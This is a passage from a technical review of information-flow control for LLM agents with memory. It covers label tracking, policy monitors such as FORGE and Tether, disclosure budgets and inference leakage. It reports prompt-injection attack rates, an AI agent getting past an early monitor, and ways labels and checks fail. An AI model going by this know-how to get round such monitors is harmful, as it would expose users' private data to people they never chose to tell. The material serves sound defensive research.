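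In the four-step trace, the calendar entry would list only the employee and the assistant as permitted readers, and the posting tool's policy would compare that list with the members of the channel. A message about the printer would pass, even in the same session, because its text doesn't come from the entry. The memory store has to keep the note's record from Monday because Tuesday's program would need it.

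A tool's policy can express conditions that a simple ranking from public to secret can't, such as requiring that a payment address come from the user's own contacts. But as Girrens and Wang note, the guarantee depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. If the developer forgets the rule for the posting tool, that tool can show a calendar entry to people who aren't on the entry's list of readers, even if the list is correct.

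### Rules over the agent's history

Labels are one way to remember the past. Another is to keep the past itself and query it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have depended on another. Policy authors write their rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. Three rules would cover the trace:

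- HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e)
- HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, e′) and HasSecret(e′)
- Deny(a) if PostsToTeam(a) and HasSecret(a)

The middle rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. It traces Tuesday's post back through Tuesday's prompt, the note and Monday's prompt to the calendar. Datalog always produces a verdict from a finite set of facts, and in one of the tests FORGE typically took less than a millisecond per decision.

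The example rule in the FORGE paper is looser. It blocks a message only if both private data and untrusted text influenced it. This is sensible against planted instructions, but it wouldn't stop the assistant's post, because nobody attacked the assistant.

The chain could also break at the note. FORGE links a tool's result to the message that called the tool. Unless the developer also links the stored note to the event that wrote it, FORGE apparently won't connect Tuesday's read to Monday's calendar. Within a single conversation, FORGE tracks information no more finely than Fides's context label does, because it treats each model response as dependent on every message in the prompt.

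FORGE can do more with rules that aren't about labels. In a drug-safety system with several agents, a policy let an agent query a US government database only after a supervising agent had approved it in the same session. Palumbo and colleagues counted 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE there were none, and the agents still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs.

Palumbo and colleagues also ran two policies on AgentDojo. One was their own version of the Fides policy, and the other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its arguments came from. Without an attack, agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the Fides-style policy, 62.5% under the other, and 83.7% with no policy. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%. This is good evidence that specific rules let agents complete more tasks than a blanket ban on acting after reading untrusted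 text. The comparison isn't a fair test of Fides, because it used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the hidden variables.

### Following data through files

Coding agents work mostly in a terminal, where one command can read, copy and send dozens of files. Sistla and colleagues built Tether to follow private data through such commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates this record into a short list of actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and forwards the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

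Tether keeps a label T for the agent's working context and a label σ(f) for the content of each file f. In simplified form, the actions change these labels as follows, where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as either.

| Action | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| The agent writes to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| A command copies file f to file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f), and T stays the same |
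| A command uploads file f | Nothing changes, but the policy checks the labels first |

In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because overwriting the file changed its label. Copying the list through more temporary files doesn't get around the block, since each copy passes the label on.

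The same rules cover the assistant's trace if the calendar and notes are files and the file labels last until Tuesday. Reading the calendar raises T, writing the note raises the note's label, and reading the note the next day raises T again before the post. But many memory systems use databases, and Tether can't yet track data inside them, only block access to them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven statements about their main policy, including that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network, however many steps the agent takes. The proofs concern Tether's list of actions, so they hold in practice only if Tether translates each command correctly. When an AI agent tried to get past an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether had missed some ways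 of linking files, but none succeeded after repairs.

On two benchmarks of realistic coding work, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs it could model and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. The language-model reviewer in Claude Code blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given the policy in writing, the reviewer stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but missed more of the harmful ones, and it never detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

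The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes runs with background processes or databases, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks, so they didn't test it on new data.

### Bringing the label back in a later session

Girrens and Wang built SPA to address the gap between Monday and Tuesday. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step would break the policy. If the plan passes, an interpreter carries it out without calling the planning model again.

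Afterwards SPA stores each result in three separate parts: the value, its label and a short description. The planning model sees only the descriptions in later sessions, so it can work out that a stored note is relevant without reading it. When the new plan retrieves the note as x, SPA restores the label:

λ(x) = λ(note) ⊔ pc

λ is the label of a value, and pc is the label of whatever decisions led to this step. Tuesday's plan would retrieve the note and post it, and SPA would reject the plan before the assistant had done anything.

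If a plan posts "good morning" only when the calendar shows no medical appointment, a missing post on Tuesday can reveal an appointment. The pc term accounts for this by giving the post the calendar's label, even though the post contains nothing from the calendar. SPA can do this because it checks the whole plan, including the branch that won't run, whereas a monitor of one run can check only what happened.

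The descriptions may be a weak point in the design because they include the user's earlier request. If the employee had typed the medical reason into Monday's request, Tuesday's planning model could copy it from there into the new plan as ordinary text. SPA would give that text the standard label for user requests, not the stricter label on the calendar.

To test memory, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, where later requests depended on earlier results. Attackers planted instructions in the data at the start. The table shows three of the five versions, all running on GPT-5.4-nano.

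| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planning model sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planning model sees only descriptions | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planning model sees only descriptions | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Labels contributed little to the low attack success rate of 0.2%, because the rate was only 0.3% without them. Planning before reading any new data had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The 0.2% is probably two runs, and Girrens and Wang mention two travel runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan. They call the attack a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory.

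The drop in completed tasks, from 62.5% to 35.3%, is substantial, but it comes mostly from checking trust rather than secrecy. SPA's labels record both, and about 45% of the runs with label checks ended in a rejected plan, typically because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. For example, a plan to pay an invoice has to take the account number from the invoice, which an outsider sent. An agent that checked only secrecy would presumably complete more tasks, but Girrens and Wang didn't test one.

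Storing labels made plans only slightly less likely to retrieve saved results. When a request needed a result that an earlier request had saved, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

### Why labels grow until little is allowed

Labels only get stricter as data mixes, because a summary can go only to people allowed to read all of its sources. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses the established name for this, label creep.

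Persistent memory makes this worse by carrying the restriction from one session to the next. If the assistant reads the note about the specialist on Tuesday, that session becomes private, along with everything the assistant writes that day, including a reminder to order coffee. When it reads the reminder on Wednesday, that session becomes private too. If the harness loads an index of notes into every prompt, as Claude Code does, one private line in the index restricts every session from the first day.

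This caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. In each, the agent had run something like a search through every file on the machine. The search opened files labelled secret, so Tether counted them as read by the agent and then blocked its harmless work.

Gregory and colleagues used a simulation without any language model to find out how much a better arrangement of agents can help. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive and let the labels spread. Their measure of lost usefulness was

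L = tool calls made under a sensitive label / all tool calls

With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central agent raised L by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to talk. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points. More agents lowered L because each one saw less, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. None of these measures could prevent label creep altogether, even with ideal links. L is only a rough guide to the harm, since a call under a sensitive label may still be allowed.

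This complicates Liu and colleagues' advice to give agents few links. With fewer links, messages pass through agents that don't need them, and every agent on the way picks up the label.

More precise tracking would help too. The Fides paper describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced a model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, so the coffee reminder could stay free of the specialist's label. The method does require extra computation.

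### How a summary loses its label

A label is stored alongside the text, so rewriting the text can lose the label. In an ordinary program, if c is the sum of a and b, software can work out c's label from the labels of a and b. No comparable calculation exists when a model reads forty messages and writes one sentence, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge.

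The label can disappear simply because the memory store has a field for the text but none for the label. It can also disappear when the tracking software looks for matching words, as Kairos does, and finds none because the model has turned "specialist, 10 to 11" into "prefers late starts on Tuesdays".

The safe remedy is to give the summary the combined labels of everything in the prompt and save them in the same record, much as MNC's derived objects inherit their limits. But if even one of the forty messages was private, the whole summary becomes private. Preventing summaries from losing their labels therefore makes label creep worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. These would restrict fewer outputs unnecessarily, but a policy based on estimates can't guarantee that nothing leaks.

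### Who approves a release

Declassification is the usual answer to label creep. The policy then protects the employee only as well as the approving person or program judges each release.

A check can use a language model to decide whether to block a message. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with an OpenClaw agent that served one person, Alex, in several settings and kept a single memory for all of them. They split it into four agents with separate memories, so that the manager's agent had to ask the personal agent when Alex was free. The personal agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments, a dinner with parents and stress over a failed pitch. A FORGE rule used a language model to check whether the answer gave reasons for Alex's absence, and blocked it because it did. The personal agent then rewrote its answer without access to the original notes, and the manager's agent received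 only the days and evenings that were taken.

This is close to what the employee would want, but Palumbo and colleagues present it as a demonstration and give no error rate. They acknowledge that the checking model could overlook a cleverly worded mention of a doctor, which would let the reason reach the manager. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also uses a content checker to approve releases to unknown recipients. Two other designs give models less authority. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point out evidence but can't authorise a release by itself. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a model can stop a release or refer it to someone else, but can't approve it.

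A person can decide whether to share the information instead. In the same OpenClaw demonstration, a client could receive results from an unreleased product only if the graph contained a vice president's approval, and no rewording by the agents could replace that approval. Agent libOS makes each approval valid once, for one sender, one destination and one exact message. The employee could approve "not 10, but 11" for the coordinator, and the assistant couldn't reuse that approval for the team channel.

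*PerMIT* (2026) uses a similar step to decide whether an agent may trust a stored note. The software displays the note and, if it is accepted, creates a new trusted copy. The paper acknowledges that all the protection then depends on that one decision.

People make such decisions badly when they have to make too many, and the Fides paper warns of this confirmation fatigue. An employee who had to approve twenty scheduling replies a day would soon click yes without reading. A standing rule that the coordinator may learn whether a proposed hour is free would avoid most of these approvals, but any mistake in the rule would affect every reply the assistant sends.

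## What leaks even when every scope is enforced?

Suppose the rule is right and every program follows it, so the coordinator can check only whether a proposed hour is free, and it deletes each reply after use. Other people may still combine several permitted facts to work out something the employee never agreed to share.

### Permitted answers that add up

On four Tuesdays in a row, the manager asks to meet the employee at 10. Each week the assistant replies "not 10, but 11", and the meeting moves. No message breaks its scope, but the manager remembers all four changes.

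Bayes' rule shows how much the manager could learn. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 1% of employees have regular medical treatment, which gives odds of 1 to 99, and that someone in treatment is three times as likely as other employees to be away on a given Tuesday morning.

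| Absences so far | Odds of regular treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |

Four harmless replies have raised the probability of treatment from remote to 45%. The starting figures are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that each absence is independent evidence. A weekly language class would explain the pattern as well as treatment does, so a manager who thought of both would put the probability of treatment below 45%.

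An agent can also combine individually harmless results from several tools that together support a sensitive conclusion. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) calls this the mosaic effect.

Ogundoyin and Ikram found no sustained build-up of disclosures over 20 turns, but they counted only the first appearance of each protected value. A fourth absence would add nothing to that count, so their result doesn't show that accumulation is a minor problem.

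### Charging for each message

One response is to limit the total. MNC-L, the extended version of MNC, estimates how much a recipient could infer from everything disclosed so far, and charges each new message for the increase. Xu and colleagues define the charge for a message d as

ΔR_t(d) = max{0, r̂(H_t ⊕ d, Z) − r̂(H_t, Z)}

Here r̂ is the estimated risk, H_t is the history of disclosures, H_t ⊕ d is that history with the new message d added, and Z is the public context. The message may go out only if its charge is at most ε_t and the sum of all charges is at most B.

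If the risk estimate were the manager's probability in the table, the four identical replies would use about 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.24 of the risk budget. A total budget of 0.25 would let the first three through and block the fourth. A check that keeps no history couldn't block only the fourth, because the replies are the same. A budget that deducts a fixed amount for each field, such as the one in *PlanTwin* (2026), would deduct the same amount for every reply, even though the fourth reveals more than the first.

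Xu and colleagues tried five budgets on their 600 negotiations. The attacker's gain is again the improvement over guessing from the public result alone.

| Total budget B | Tasks completed | Strongest attacker's gain | Runs where the system withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
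| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Up to 1.0, a larger budget meant more completed tasks and more leakage. Raising it to 2.0 only added leakage.

The budget looks less useful when compared with MNC-C, which has no budget. MNC-C completed 56.7% of the negotiations with an attacker's gain of 3.5 points. The budget improved on that privacy result only when set to 0.2 or below, which lowered task success by at least 7.5 points compared with MNC-C. The comparison is rough because the runs with a budget could also hand work to a broker. Each negotiation was also a single task, so the budget had little history to use. Xu and colleagues report that tracking history reduced leakage in repeated scheduling, which is closer to the four Tuesdays.

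Blocking a message doesn't guarantee silence either: Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, notes that a refusal can itself reveal something.

### A budget in bits

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, measure leakage by how much a message improves the recipient's best guess:

leakage = log₂(probability of the best guess afterwards / probability of the best guess before)

Leaking one bit makes the best guess at the private information twice as likely to be right, and leaking 4 bits makes it 16 times as likely. Before a message leaves, a local model marks the private parts and proposes to keep, generalise, replace or remove each one. A fixed program looks up how many bits to count for that version, doubles the number for a recipient that might keep records or quadruples it for a hostile one, and adds the result to a ledger. If the total would exceed the budget, the program tries a less revealing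 version. If no version fits the budget and still does the job, it blocks the message or asks the user.

Xie and Li prove that the recorded deductions never exceed the budget, even if an attacker takes over the local model. But the deductions limit what a recipient can actually infer only if they are large enough, which Xie and Li can measure but not prove. They set the deductions by having language models play the recipient. In tests against the same models, the deductions covered the measured leakage for 96.6% of released items. Against stronger models, this fell to 92.1%, below the 95% target. A safety margin and a second check raised it to 95.3%.

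The budget made a large difference in long tasks. In runs of up to 50 steps, filters that judged one message at a time had let total leakage exceed 4 bits by steps 18 to 24. OCELOT's leakage levelled off near 1 bit, and it completed 82.6% of the tasks. CaMeL leaked only slightly more than OCELOT but blocked 58.3% of the tasks, because it can only release or withhold a field, not make it less precise.

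OCELOT would still need changes to handle the four Tuesdays. Its main ledger covers one task, so each weekly booking would start with a fresh budget. The size of the budget also has to suit the secret. By default, OCELOT assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, so a recipient who becomes certain of a yes-or-no fact has gained only 1 bit, which a 4-bit budget could allow.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, tries to reduce leakage during training instead. It considers a chain of N agents, each with its own private data. If every agent's output reveals at most ε about that agent's data, the final output can reveal no more than

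(2^N − 1)ε

about all the private data together. For five agents the limit is 31ε. The growth they measured was much gentler. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answering medical questions, average leakage about doubled, from 0.49 to 1.05, as the chain grew from two agents to five.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri then trained the models with a penalty for outputs that depended on private data. This reduced leakage to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, but success on harmless tasks fell by 6 percentage points in both cases. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. It also keeps no record of earlier disclosures, so it can't block a fourth reply because of what the first three revealed.

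### What the risk estimate depends on

A disclosure budget is reliable only if its assumptions about the recipient are correct. If the manager had started with a 10% suspicion instead of 1%, the same four absences would have raised it to 90%. The manager might also have seen the employee outside the clinic, which no ledger would record. Xu and colleagues tune their estimator on one set of scenarios, then freeze it for the tests, and they limit their privacy claims to the five attackers they tried. A recipient who knows more or reasons better than assumed could learn more than estimated.

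Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *DP-MemView*, avoid guessing what the recipient already believes. They use differential privacy, which limits how much private data can change the probability of any output. For each protected attribute, such as a health condition, it guarantees that

odds afterwards ≤ e^B × odds before

With a budget B of about 1.1, e^B is about 3. All of an assistant's answers together could then raise a recipient's suspicion from 1% to at most 2.9%, however many answers they saw.

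To achieve this, the system never shows the stored memories to the model that writes the answers. Instead, it gives the model a general instruction, such as to offer meal advice that is careful about blood sugar. It picks the instruction partly at random, favoring the more useful ones, and switches to a generic one when the budget runs out. The guarantee covers both the text and that switch.

However, somebody has to list every memory that could point to the attribute, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they miss. The method also suits advice better than scheduling. The coordinator needs a true answer about Tuesday at 10, and a partly random one could result in a meeting the employee can't attend.

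### When no short answer is safe

MNC works best when a brief result is enough for the recipient. Xu and colleagues wrote 400 cases in which a brief result isn't always enough, because the task needs some information derived from the private facts. They also tested a trusted broker, a separate component that receives the private data, does the computation and returns only an authorised result or a failure code.

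| Policy | Tasks completed | Cases exposing forbidden information | Cases sent to the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% | None |
| Monitor alone | 82.8% | 49.2% | None |
| MNC-C | 68.4% | 4.2% | None |
| MNC-L | 64.1% | 2.9% | None |
| MNC-L with a broker | 80.4% | 1.6% | 41.6% |

The broker recovered most of the lost task success and reduced exposure further. It could also help with the four Tuesdays. If the manager asked for any free hour that week and the broker compared both calendars and returned only a time, the manager wouldn't learn that the employee was busy at 10.

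But in the earlier negotiations, adding the broker to MNC-L reduced task success from 47.3% to 37.8%, about the same rate as with raw sharing. The attacker's gain fell only from 2.6 points to 1.7. The coordinator often couldn't continue its plan from the bare result it got back. Xu and colleagues counted 293 such planning failures, compared with 102 for MNC-C. The broker also increased the amount of text by 43% and the delay by about half.

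A broker is therefore a reasonable fallback for tasks with a clear question and a short answer, but a poor default for open-ended ones. It also collects everyone's private data in one place. The experiment assumes the broker is trustworthy, so a real one would need its own limits on logs and memory.

### Facts the text never mentions

A single message can also reveal a fact that it doesn't state. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator can guess from these requests that the user has diabetes.

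The researchers gave five current models invented memories about health, religion or money, then had them answer routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. Another model read each reply and made as many as three guesses about the user. The researchers counted only tasks that didn't require the sensitive fact, and subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the right attribute when the memory didn't contain it.

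When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases over five replies. The guesser still identified it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, as the guesser's success rate stayed between 25% and 29%. A hotel clerk probably wouldn't study a booking as closely as a model told to find secrets, but a company that collects thousands of bookings could run such a model on all of them.

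A person can see the clue in a request for a low-sugar breakfast. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that a reader might miss, such as changes in length, formatting or style. They took one invented person from CIMemories and put random selections from 15 of that person's memories into Claude Opus 4.6's prompt. The model then wrote ordinary messages. The researchers used messages whose prompts they knew to train a small model to tell whether a particular memory had been in the prompt.

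They scored it by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections, so that random guessing scores 0.

| Who examined the messages | Score | Memories detected when false alarms were 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained on Claude's outputs | 0.319 | 14.0% |
| A general model looking for stated memories | 0.058 | 8.2% |

The trained model detected some memories that the text never discussed, but it was far from reliable. It scored 0.319, recognising 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reporting 32% of those that weren't. Some of its successes involved memories that the message stated openly, and others may have come from clues like the low-sugar breakfast. The test covered only one person and one writing model, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a stranger's email.

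The effect was much stronger with protected numbers. The researchers told eight models to keep a number secret, then gave them harmless tasks. With the most revealing tasks, they recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude. Models tended to avoid the secret number when they wrote other numbers, so its absence revealed it. Telling Claude more emphatically to protect the number made it leak more. However, two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more, and open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing.

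These results are a problem for systems that check labels only by examining the output. If such a system finds no words from the appointment in an email, it may treat the email as unrelated, even though the appointment influenced how the model wrote it. Fides avoids this mistake by giving the whole context a single label, but that protection fails if a person or program later approves the email for release by reading only its text.

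The more dependable remedy is to keep the appointment out of the prompt whenever the task doesn't need it. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that a secret doesn't affect the rest of their output, but nobody yet knows how to do that for secrets in ordinary language.

### When the scope itself is wrong

All these protections rely on the scope matching what the employee wants. Whether it does depends on who writes the rules and how much time they have.

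OCELOT relies on a specialist to draft the rules for each kind of task. Other people then test the rules on at least 100 realistic examples, and a team spends at least 20 hours trying to get private data past them. In an early trial, the reviewers agreed least about whether a recipient needed a given fact, and Xie and Li had to clarify that rule. A company could do this work for a dozen common tasks, but not for every new request to a general assistant.

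A language model could write the rules faster, but models tend to allow too much. In *RAISE* (2026), access rules written by GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive permission and 20.3% of those for excessive restriction. Those written by Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively. In an example from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a policy mentions "the assigned nurse", but the model writes a rule that admits any nurse. The same mistake in the employee's scope would turn "the meeting coordinator" into any scheduling agent. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies that should have forbidden something were wrong.

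Such rules can pass automated checks but may still be wrong. In *Reparo* (2026), 99% to 100% of generated policies passed the checks for correct form. In two of the three policy languages, however, the policies' decisions matched a separate set of tests only 76% to 87% of the time. Models also wrote those tests, so some of the disagreements may be errors in the tests.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used a second model to compare each extracted rule with its source sentence, and that model found 94.6% of 650 planted errors. But the most common real error was a permission or duty that the first model hadn't recorded as a rule at all, so the second model had nothing to compare. The system needed separate, fixed checks for these omissions.

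The employee could write the scope instead. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set its own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

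The group that set its own rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points fewer than the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the agent was working. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people approved more under their own rules. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on time and fatigue.

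People differ in what they want to share, so a ready-made scope won't suit everyone, even though it would save them the trouble of setting their own. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey of 203 Americans in which few requests to share data got the same answer from everyone, and the same person might share a location with one app but not another. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, likewise found that models working from general privacy norms missed individual preferences. A company rule that shares employees' free hours but hides why they are busy would probably suit most of them, but someone with treatment every Tuesday might want to hide the hours as well.
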